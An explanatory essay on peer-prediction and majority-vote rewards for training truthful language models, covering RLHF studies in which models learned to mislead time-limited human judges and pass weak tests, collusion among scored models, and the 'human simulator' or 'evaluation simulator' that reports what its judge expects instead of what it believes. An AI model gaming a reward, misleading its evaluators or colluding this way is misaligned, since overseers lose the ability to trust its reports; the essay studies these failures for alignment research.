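# Peer-prediction and consensus scores as a training reward for truthful language models, and the risk of goal misgeneralisation

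## Training for truth when people cannot check the answers

Peer prediction is a method from economics for getting honest reports from people when nobody can check those reports against the truth. It pays each participant according to how much their report helps to predict somebody else's. Researchers have used it mostly in crowdsourcing, where an organiser buys ratings or judgements from strangers. Some now propose using it to train language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, while others propose a simpler reward for agreeing with the majority. Both methods are attractive because they don't need a person who knows the right answer. However, it is unclear whether a model trained with such a reward would learn to report what it believes or to say what other models would say.

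### How ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. This makes it fluent, but people write false things as well as true ones, and a plausible continuation may not be a correct answer, so developers train the model further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to read every answer in a long training run would cost too much. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

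This last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever answers score highly. Nobody shows it a correct answer during this step, so the score is its only information about what the developers want.

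Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but takes fewer steps, because it needs no separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. They measure this gain against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it. They can assemble all the pairs before training begins.

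Both methods work with scores from any source, human or not. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use DPO without human ratings. They collect several models' answers to each question, rank the answers by a peer-prediction score, and pair the highest-ranked answer with the lowest.

### When the rater cannot tell

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers want correct answers, but can collect only a limited amount of approval from people with limited time, and end up training on a reward model's score. If raters overlook subtle errors or favour a confident tone, the reward model learns to do the same, and training then favours answers that exploit these weaknesses. The language model is therefore rewarded for convincing people, which is equivalent to rewarding it for telling the truth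 only if people can tell true answers from false ones.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs. The researchers based the reward for programs on the behaviour of human checkers, who typically tried two or three simple test cases in a pilot study. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, out of 34 on average.

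After training, people judged the model's work, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. On the reading task, with a reward model built for that task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Feedback from the judges suggests this happened because the model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the tests a person would think of trying.

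These were small models even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and three minutes is a harsh limit for a passage of that length. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the time limit. It requires only that the checker can't tell whether an answer is correct, and if the question is hard enough, that is true even with a week to check.

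In one example from mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

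OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the release, that it has translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Somebody has to read the other proofs, which is slow work even for specialists. One mathematician reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told reporters that he expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

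A computer-checked proof may also differ from the argument that people read. OpenAI released a Lean proof with an earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution.

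A sign error is an ordinary mistake, and none of this is evidence that the model learned to fool careless readers. The difficulty is people's limited capacity to check the work. If the company had wanted human ratings of all 722 manuscripts as a training signal, the only defensible rating for many of them in October would have been "don't know yet". Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can in principle check a proof, whereas nobody has an equivalent of Lean for a medical prognosis or an explanation of why a war began.

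### A rolling circle

In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues introduce the alternative with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it returns to its starting point. How many full turns does it make?

The small circle makes 4 full turns as it rolls around the large one. Its centre travels along a circle of radius 1 + 3 = 4, so its path is 8π long, and 8π divided by the small circumference, 2π, is 4. The obvious answer is 3, which comes from dividing the large circumference, 6π, by 2π. That would be right if the small circle were rolling along a straight line of length 6π, but following the curved track all the way round adds one full turn.

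According to the slides, the same problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college-entrance test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

That mistake illustrates the difference between "truthful" and "honest", which people often use interchangeably. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the speaker, human or model, thinks is most probable. Assuming the setter believed the answer key, it was honest but not truthful. A person who believed the answer was 3 but said 4 to be contrary would be giving a truthful answer dishonestly.

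Even a perfect reward for honesty can only get a model to report what it already believes. The formal guarantees from Qiu and colleagues concern honesty in this sense, since they define an honest participant as one who reports its own answer unaltered. To get true answers, one must also assume that the participants' beliefs are mostly right, or at least that the score favours those who know more. Answer keys are a form of human supervision too, and they can be wrong. A model trained on that SAT key would have been rewarded for the incorrect answer, 3.

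Suppose ten people try the puzzle, and seven say 3 while three say 4. A consensus reward, given for matching the majority's answer, goes to the seven and not to the three. If the ten were language models in training, the three that correctly said 4 would be learning to say 3. On questions that most participants get right, a majority vote is an easy and quite good substitute for the answer key. It fails on questions with an attractive wrong answer, where one would particularly want help. Qiu and colleagues add that voting works only where the possible answers are few and distinct, so it cannot grade a page of reasoning, and that with just two participants any disagreement is a tie.

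Peer prediction adds a second question. In the slides' example, audience members give their own answer and also their best guess at what a random person in the room would say. Someone who fell for the obvious answer, 3, will usually expect others to say 3 too. Someone who found the right answer, 4, has probably noticed the trap and can therefore predict that others will say 3.

The simplest version involves two people, Alice and Bob. Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will answer 3. Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will answer 3. Alice's prediction is right and Bob's is wrong, so the rule ranks Alice as better informed. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of geometry. It is based on the idea that a person with more information can simulate a person with less, but not the reverse.

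This is too strong as a claim about people. Somebody who has worked with gears for thirty years may answer 4 at once and have no idea that anyone is tempted to say 3. Qiu and colleagues say the result is provable only under strong assumptions, including that everyone answers honestly. The simple rule is easy to beat if people answer dishonestly. Alice can win the comparison with a worthless answer by saying 17, or any other number that Bob would never guess, and still predicting that he will say 3.

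Their solution is to stop asking for separate predictions and add a third party, Carol. Carol estimates how likely Bob's answer is, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after seeing it. The more Alice's answer improves Carol's estimate, the higher Alice's score. A random 17 does not help Carol predict Bob's answer, so Alice earns nothing for it. This is the peer-prediction score in outline. Alice and Bob are called participants. Alice is the source, because she is being scored, Bob is the target, and Carol is the expert. The term "expert" is a little misleading, because in these experiments the expert may be a far weaker model than the participants.

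The circle fits the repaired version less well than the simple one. Alice's answer now has to serve two purposes, and a bare "4" gives Carol no obvious reason to expect a "3" from Bob. If anything, a "3" from somebody else would be a better clue. An explanation that mentions the trap could serve both purposes, and Qiu and colleagues do score written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words long, in which the final answer is a small part. Experiments would have to test whether the extra text conveys enough of what the better-informed participant knows, because the puzzle cannot show this.

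### What the proponents hope for

Qiu and colleagues want to do the job of RLHF "without reward hacking on human feedback signal", and they write that, if the scheme works, the result would be a "non-hackable/less hackable" alternative. "Less hackable" is the easier claim to defend. Human participants could still join the pool alongside the models, partly to give human preferences some weight and partly because a more varied pool is harder to coordinate against the scoring.

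The same slides acknowledge two gaps. A participant who knows that she alone holds a piece of information has no incentive to reveal it, because it cannot help anyone predict the others. The participants might also collude, either with each other or with the expert. The proposed remedy for both is a large and diverse group, which the slides describe as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

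An earlier proposal for a reward of this sort appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI-safety researchers. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) suggested asking a model questions, asking a second copy whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to get the verdict "truthful" more often. He called the idea extremely naive and expected little from it. He thought the model would probably adapt the style of its answers to look truthful to itself, and he did not know whether any real gain would extend beyond the training questions. One commenter had heard of similar unpublished experiments that did help. A weakness of the method is that the judge shares the model's mistaken beliefs. In the rolling-circle example, a model that believes the answer is 3 will also approve that answer when it acts as judge.

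A training reward can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Reward misspecification means that the reward favours something other than what the designers want, as a majority vote does on the circle problem. Reward hacking means that a model exploits such a flaw to raise its reward. The models that Wen and colleagues trained did this by writing incorrect programs that passed the simple tests. Goal misgeneralisation means that a model does well in training and then competently pursues a different goal in new situations. For example, if a model's peers were always right on the training questions, the model could learn to say what its peers would say.

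## What the theorems on peer prediction prove

A peer-prediction score might itself reward something other than truthful reporting, regardless of what a model learns from it. Economists have studied this problem for two decades for human participants, and have proved which reports earn a participant the most. Their theorems describe the best choice for someone who understands the payments, but not what a model would learn from being trained on the score.

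Papers on peer prediction call a participant "truthful" if it reports its private signal, meaning whatever it believes or has observed about the question. A truthful report in this sense is honest, but it can still be false because the signal may be wrong.

### From agreement to prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) as a way to get honest product reviews. In an example from their 2004 working paper, half of all products are high-quality and half low-quality. A customer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a high-quality product and a 45% chance with a low-quality one, so 65% of all experiences are good. Suppose a shop pays each customer for matching another customer's report. Someone who has had a bad experience still thinks the other customer has a 54% chance of a good one. She will therefore report a good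 experience, and the shop won't get the bad reviews, which it needs most.

Miller and colleagues propose that the organiser turn her report into a forecast of the other customer's report, and pay her according to how good the forecast is. This requires a scoring rule, and the logarithmic rule matters most for language models. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61 if she announces 70%. She expects −0.76 if she announces 90%, and −0.69 if she announces 50%. Economists call a rule "strictly proper" when announcing what one believes gives a higher expected score than announcing anything else. The scores are negative because probabilities are below 1, and an organiser can add a constant to make them positive without changing the incentives.

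If the customer honestly reports her bad experience, the organiser forecasts a 54% chance of a good report from the other customer. That is also her own belief, and her expected score is −0.69. If she falsely reports a good experience, the organiser's forecast rises to 71% and her expected score falls to −0.75. She does better by being honest, even though she expects the other customer to disagree with her.

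However, the organiser must know all the probabilities in the example. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. They would also let raters with different beliefs report those beliefs, preferably before trying the product.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme, meaning that no customer can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Calling every product good is also an equilibrium, and customers can do it without trying the product. If they all do, they score ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest customers average. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, mention an online experiment in which participants coordinated in this way.

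Economists call such an equilibrium uninformative, because the reports no longer depend on what anybody observed. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, identified every equilibrium for questions with two possible signals and adjusted the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, the organiser must still know all the probabilities.

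Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking each participant for a forecast as well as an answer. His method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted. In the version that Schoenebeck and Yu set out, the organiser compares each participant with one randomly chosen peer and computes:

information score = ln(share of the others who gave your answer) − ln(share the peer predicted for your answer)

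prediction score = ln(probability you gave to the peer's answer) − ln(share of the others who gave the peer's answer)

total = prediction score + α × information score, where α is greater than 1

Unlike a vote, the information score can favour a minority answer, as in the rolling-circle puzzle. Suppose 70% of a large crowd answer 3, 30% correctly answer 4, and everyone predicted a split of 90% to 10%. The information score is then ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 for answering 4 and ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25 for answering 3. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than predicted. Prelec shows that honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. But the proof requires an infinitely large crowd whose members are statistically interchangeable, and a handful of different language models does not meet those conditions.

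### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu need only three participants, who may differ systematically, and an organiser who knows nothing about the probabilities. The source, target and expert have the roles of Alice, Bob and Carol, and the source's score measures how much its answer improves the expert's forecast:

score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer leads the expert to raise the probability of the target's actual answer from 50% to 68%, the source earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31. The target earns nothing. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that participants do not know whether they will be source or target, so both have the same reason to answer honestly. The expert earns the sum of the logarithmic scores of its two forecasts, so it has a reason to forecast as well as it can.

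If the expert's probabilities are correct, the expected value of the source's score equals the mutual information between the two answers, written I(S; T). Mutual information measures how much one learns about T by seeing S, and it is zero when the two are independent. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information.

The data-processing inequality states that altering one of two quantities without further information cannot raise the mutual information between them. Blurring, relabelling or discarding parts of an answer can at best preserve that mutual information. Schoenebeck and Yu use this to prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that the three participants' total payment is higher there than in any other equilibrium except those that only relabel the signals. Their proof assumes that everyone shares the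 same prior and that any two different signals would lead to different forecasts in some situation. Other strictly proper scoring rules also make honesty an equilibrium for the source, but only the logarithmic rule gives this result about total payment.

In a relabelling, everyone swaps answers in the same way, such as saying "yes" for no and "no" for yes. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that a mechanism cannot distinguish this from honesty without extra knowledge of how common each signal is. It would be an odd thing for people to coordinate on, and Schoenebeck and Yu add that it takes as much effort as telling the truth, so lazy participants gain nothing from it.

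Qiu and colleagues apply the source's score to n participants and m experts. Each pair of participants takes the roles of source and target, and every expert makes a forecast for every pair. A participant's final score is the average of its scores as a source. A language model can act as the expert because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of the target's answer, once with the source's answer included in the input and once without.

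Schoenebeck and Yu themselves suggested using a learning algorithm as the expert. They thought this would be more robust in another version of their mechanism, which rewards the target, rather than the source, for the improvement in the forecast. That version only needs the second forecast to be better than the first, and the second may draw on many participants' answers. Rewarding the source requires an expert that can learn something from one participant's answer alone, which is harder for a weak model.

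### A yes/no question

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true, and each participant is independently right 80% of the time. Two honest participants agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When they agree, the source scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307, and when they disagree it scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446. Its expected score is therefore 0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 = 0.066 nats.

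If everyone else is honest, a participant that always reports the opposite of its belief agrees with its peers 32% of the time. The table shows the expected scores for this strategy and some coordinated ones.

| Participants' strategy | Expert's forecasts | Expected score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Assume honesty | 0.066 |
| One lies, the others are honest | Assume honesty | −0.205 for the liar |
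| All lie | Assume honesty | 0.066 |
| All always say "yes" | Relearned from the new answers | 0 |
| All always say "yes" | Frozen, still assume honesty | 0.307 |

Lying alone lowers a participant's score, but participants who lie together score exactly as much as honest ones, because two liars agree as often as two honest participants. Always saying "yes" scores zero if the expert accounts for the habit, since it then predicts "yes" with certainty before seeing the source's answer. If the expert doesn't account for the habit, it keeps counting each agreement as evidence of shared knowledge, and these uninformative answers score more than four times as much as honest ones.

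The expert in Qiu and colleagues' experiments falls between the two. Its parameters do not change, but its prompt includes three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so it might detect that both always say "yes". But if an expert learns that one participant always says the opposite of what it believes, it can reverse that participant's answers. The lone liar then also scores 0.066, instead of the −0.205 it gets when the expert expects honesty.

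Learning from earlier questions also assumes that they resemble the present one. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) states this assumption for mechanisms that use many questions: participants must be unable to tell the questions apart except by their private signals. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of two reviewers who agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies. An algorithm that sees only their ratings would learn a misleading average. A language model can also read the question, so it might notice that the question concerns a comedy.

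Expected scores also do not show what happens on a single question. Suppose three honest participants answer "yes", "yes" and "no". Each "yes" matches one peer and contradicts the other, averaging −0.069 across the two, while the "no" contradicts both and scores −0.446. On a bare yes/no question with even odds, ranking answers by this score gives the same winner as a majority vote.

Majority voting and peer prediction can reward different answers when one answer is more likely in advance. In Miller and colleagues' product example, 65% of experiences are good overall. Suppose that only 60% of a large group report a good experience with one product. A majority vote rewards "good", but the peer-prediction score rewards "bad", as it does whenever the share of good reports is below about 63%. "Bad" is also the better verdict, because 60% is closer to the 45% expected of a low-quality product than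 to the 85% expected of a high-quality one. Peer prediction can correct for a popular default answer, but only if the expert has an accurate idea of how popular the default usually is.

### The guarantees for language models

Qiu and colleagues state two theorems. Theorem 1 assumes a shared prior, meaning all participants and experts agree on how probable each combination of private answers is. Under that assumption, honest answers and honest forecasts form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each party maximises its expected payoff given its own private information. By the same theorem, no other equilibrium gives any party a higher payoff, averaged over the possible private answers.

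To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, suppose everyone is honest except one source, which reports σ(s) when its true answer is s. Its expected loss from doing so is the average of ln P(t | s) − ln P(t | σ(s)), where t is the target's answer. This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the source cannot expect to gain by altering its answer.

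The comparison with other equilibria uses the data-processing inequality. In any equilibrium, the experts interpret the reports correctly, whatever code the participants use. The source's expected score for each target is then the mutual information between the two altered answers, and

I(σ(S); σ(T)) ≤ I(σ(S); T) ≤ I(S; T).

The last quantity is the score for honest reporting. In the yes/no example, honest reporting and universal lying both reach this maximum of 0.066, and always saying "yes" scores zero.

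This argument works for the participants but not for the experts, even though the theorem is stated for every party. An expert scores highest when answers are easy to predict. On the yes/no question, its expected score per round is −1.32 if everyone is honest and zero if everyone always says "yes". In Schoenebeck and Yu's original mechanism, the source's reward subtracts the logarithm of the first forecast's probability three times instead of once. The source cannot affect that forecast, so the factor of 3 doesn't change its incentives, but it makes the total reward equal to twice the mutual information. Honesty then gives a total of 0.13, compared with zero for always saying "yes".

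Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of 3 to make the scores more stable, and acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee about total scores. In their version, the combined expected score of the source and expert is −1.25 for honest answers and zero for constant answers. This makes no difference while the expert is a fixed model that receives no reward. It would matter if developers trained the experts along with the participants, which Qiu and colleagues list in their slides as future work.

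Theorem 2 relaxes the shared prior, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It assumes instead that each participant and expert has its own prior, drawn independently from the same population of priors. A large enough pool then makes honesty approximately an equilibrium, because a lie that suits one expert's peculiar beliefs gains little from a large, varied group. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by departing alone, if the number of participants n and the number of experts m are both at least

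(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly any participant's answer can be associated with another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the chance that someone gives a particular answer. Both limits are expressed as differences in logarithms. Qiu and colleagues suggest that they exist if, for example, everyone always gives each option in a multiple-choice question at least a 1% chance.

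For a yes/no question with I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 626 participants and 626 experts. That may be too few, because the proof has a term with ε² where the theorem has ε. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random quantities strays from its expected value. Using ε² in the formula raises the minimum to about 7,900. A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also larger than the expected reward for honesty in the yes/no example.

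Free-form answers require more participants because there are so many possible answers. Qiu and colleagues give the example of ASCII strings of up to about 1,000 characters. With the other values unchanged, the formula as stated requires about 795,000 participants for such strings.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller pool might also work. But the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the training experiment in the same paper, which used four participants and one expert. That expert was also far weaker than the participants, so its prior is hard to regard as another draw from the same population. The theorem formally applies to a variant of the score that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, a difference Qiu and colleagues consider minor. It also shows only that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, not that it scores higher than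 other equilibria.

### Coordinated participants

Both theorems compare honesty with what a participant could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. Qiu and colleagues say that the theorems do not cover collusion, in which several participants deviate together.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) examines groups that deviate together, and gives an example in which each member of a group has 39 allies and 60 honest peers. We can apply those numbers to the yes/no question by having 40 of 100 participants always say "yes" while the expert is frozen. Each member of the group then earns 0.307 from each ally and an average of −0.069 from each honest peer, because honest peers say "yes" half the time. The average over all 99 peers is 0.079, more than the 0.066 available if everyone is honest. A group needs at least 37 members to gain this way. A group of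 ten would lose, so a larger pool makes collusion harder for a group of fixed size. It doesn't help if the group grows in proportion, as it might if developers filled the pool with copies of a few models.

Participants could also coordinate on lying. If the expert assumes honesty and a fraction f of a participant's peers lie, the participant scores 0.271 × (1 − 2f) more by being honest than by lying. This advantage is zero when half the peers lie and negative when more than half do. Qiu and colleagues found that deceptive majorities won in one of their tests, but not in another with a weaker expert.

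*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a stronger property called dominant truthfulness, which means that honesty scores higher than any strategy except relabelling the answers, if the participant believes that at least one informative peer is honest. This would protect an honest participant against a large group that always says "yes", though not against one that consistently lies. Qiu and colleagues do not claim this property in either of their theorems.

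### Shared mistakes and private knowledge

The score can favour a wrong answer even without collusion. Suppose each participant on the yes/no question is independently wrong 80% of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading. They still agree 68% of the time, and honesty still earns 0.066. The calculation does not distinguish participants who are usually right from those who are usually wrong.

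Participants can earn even more from mistakes they share. Suppose every peer takes its answer from the same web page, which is right 80% of the time. A participant that copies the page lets the expert predict the target with certainty, and earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.693. Another participant, which works out the answer for itself and is right 95% of the time, matches the page with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. It earns only 0.154 for reporting its own belief, even if the expert knows exactly how often the two agree. It would earn 4.5 times as much by copying the page.

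This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which covers participants that alter their own private answer. Altering an independently reached answer won't reproduce the page. The theorem doesn't cover a participant that has its own belief, also knows what its peers will say, and can choose which to report. A capable language model is likely to be in that position, since it has read much of what its peers have read.

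A defender of the method can reply that participants don't face this choice when they can give free-form answers. On the rolling-circle puzzle, a participant could write that the answer is 4 but that most people say 3. The expert then has enough information to predict a mistaken target, and the participant earns the full 0.693 while telling the truth.

That is a good reply, but it only removes the penalty for including the correct answer and doesn't create a reward for it. If all the peers copy the page, an answer that gives only the usual mistake also scores 0.693, so adding the correct answer makes no difference. Adding it raises the score only if some of the peers have access to it independently.

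In the extreme case, where nobody else has the knowledge, it earns no reward because its mutual information with every other answer is zero. A large, diverse pool of peers, which Qiu and colleagues suggest as a heuristic remedy, may help little because the score is an average over peers. If one peer in 99 has the same knowledge, and the reward against that peer alone would be 0.693, the average reward is 0.007. Adding peers raises the average only if it increases the proportion who have the knowledge.

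### From an equilibrium to a training run

At an equilibrium, no participant can raise its reward by changing only its own strategy. Training starts somewhere else and follows gradients, making small changes in whichever direction currently raises the reward. On the yes/no question with an expert that assumes honesty, the reward pushes each participant towards honesty if a quarter of its peers lie, and equally hard towards lying if three-quarters do. Theorem 1 holds in both cases, but the direction training takes depends on where it starts.

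The incentive to be honest can also vanish. Theorem 1 proves only that altering an answer never scores higher than honesty, so the two may score the same. Schoenebeck and Yu make honesty score strictly higher by assuming that different signals lead to different forecasts. If an expert is too weak to follow the source's reasoning, it may make the same forecast whatever answer the source gives. Every answer then scores zero, and training does not favour the honest one.

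The theorems also treat each participant's private answer as fixed and cover only the decision whether to report it. Training changes the parameters that produce both the answer and the report, so a model could score higher by changing how it arrives at its answer, for instance by relying more on whatever sways its peers' answers. It would still be honest in the theorems' sense, because it would report its own answer, but that answer would be less independent.

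Qiu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation with training pairs assembled in advance, so participants cannot respond to one another or develop collusion during training. However, the equilibrium argument doesn't apply to this setup. Theorem 1 compares the scores one participant would get from honesty and from lying while its peers stay the same, whereas the training pairs compare different participants' answers to the same question. On a simple yes/no question, the second comparison reduces to a majority vote. The theorems make the score a reasonable candidate for a reward, but only experiments can show whether it works as one.

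### Adding a few checked answers

Many of these problems arise because the score is never checked against the truth. Even a few trusted answers would break the symmetry between honesty and universal lying. On 20 yes/no questions with trusted answers, participants who are right 80% of the time would get 16 right on average if they were honest and 4 if they all lied. Always saying "yes" would get about 10 right.

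*Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* studies how best to use such checks when careful work takes effort, as it does for students who grade one another's assignments. It shows that uninformative equilibria are unavoidable whenever participants can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as a text label or a picture. Students might all grade essays by length, for example, and agree closely without reading any of them. Language models could similarly rely on some superficial feature of a question. An expert that recognises the feature would include it in its first forecast and give no reward for it, but a weak expert might miss it and give a reward of up to 0.693 on a yes/no question.

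The paper then considers adding a limited number of checks by trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, and compares peer prediction with a simpler scheme. With some probability, the organiser checks a participant's report against the trusted evaluation and pays for agreement. Otherwise, the organiser pays the participant regardless of the report. This scheme gives stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms and requires fewer checks.

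Peers add little here, as the yes/no question shows. If the organiser checks 5% of answers and pays 1 for each checked answer that is correct, honesty earns 0.04 on average from the checks, always saying "yes" earns 0.025, and lying earns 0.01. That ordering doesn't depend on what anybody else does, so there is no bad equilibrium to coordinate on.

This is a serious challenge to peer prediction wherever people can check a random sample of the questions. But the original proposal was to train models on questions that people cannot check. Spot checks give a participant a reason to be careful with every question only if any question might be checked. A model that can recognise which questions people cannot check has no such reason on those questions, and giving it the same reward for every answer would teach it nothing about them. Peer prediction gives different answers different scores on those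 questions, so it may still be useful.

Developers can test the scoring on questions that have trusted answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several models as experts on a small set of these and keeping the one that performs best. The same set could show whether the participants have settled on always saying "yes". But an expert that performs well on questions people can check may not do so on harder ones, where a model's peers are also more likely to share a mistake.

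## Why a correct score can still teach the wrong goal

Even if honest answers scored highest on every question in a training run, developers would not know whether the model would be honest later, when they want it to be but nobody is scoring its answers. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auctioneer doesn't face the developers' problem, because he needs honest bids only until the object is sold.

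Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use such auctions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to explain how training a model differs from mechanism design, the branch of economics that includes peer prediction. A mechanism designer takes participants' goals as given and sets payments to suit them, whereas training shapes the goals themselves. Developers need those goals to lead the model to answer honestly even when it receives no reward.

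### Reporting the facts or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show if the system follows a given plan. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. But a plan's video might look good because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to get the video right, but people see a diamond whether it is real or fake.

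The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They could train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell exactly what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video fools people, which is when the developers most need the reporter.

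Even one wrong label favours the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains this with a list of answers marked right or wrong. If the questioner has marked one incorrectly, "say what the questioner believes" fits the whole list and "tell the truth" does not. If there are no mistakes, both rules fit equally well, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this second case. They think there are plausible ways to remove labelling errors, and that the problem is hard enough without them.

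One remedy is to add cases that fool the usual judge but have a correct label from another source. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the result herself. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate someone who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. It would pass this harder test and still miss a trick that no human would think of.

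### Two theorems about the judge

Friedl and colleagues express this argument mathematically with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams use arrows to show what influences what, and they include the model's decision and its reward. Developers can base the reward only on things they observe. If they can't observe the truth directly, the truth can affect the reward only through somebody's judgement of it.

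In one example, a model labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and is rewarded when its label matches a human engineer's. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" produce identical labels there. They produce different labels for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best under both in every training situation. They call an agent "robustly capable" in a set of situations if it follows a best policy in each of them. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation has two conditions:

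1. The agent is robustly capable in all the training situations, as measured by the training objective.
2. In new situations it is robustly capable as measured by some other objective, but does very badly by the training objective.

The second condition excludes ordinary incompetence, such as mislabelling subtle code because the model can't follow it. A model has misgeneralised in this sense if it detects the fault and still labels the code "correct" because the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, meaning one that gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct instead of the answer it believes. The evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that determines the reward.

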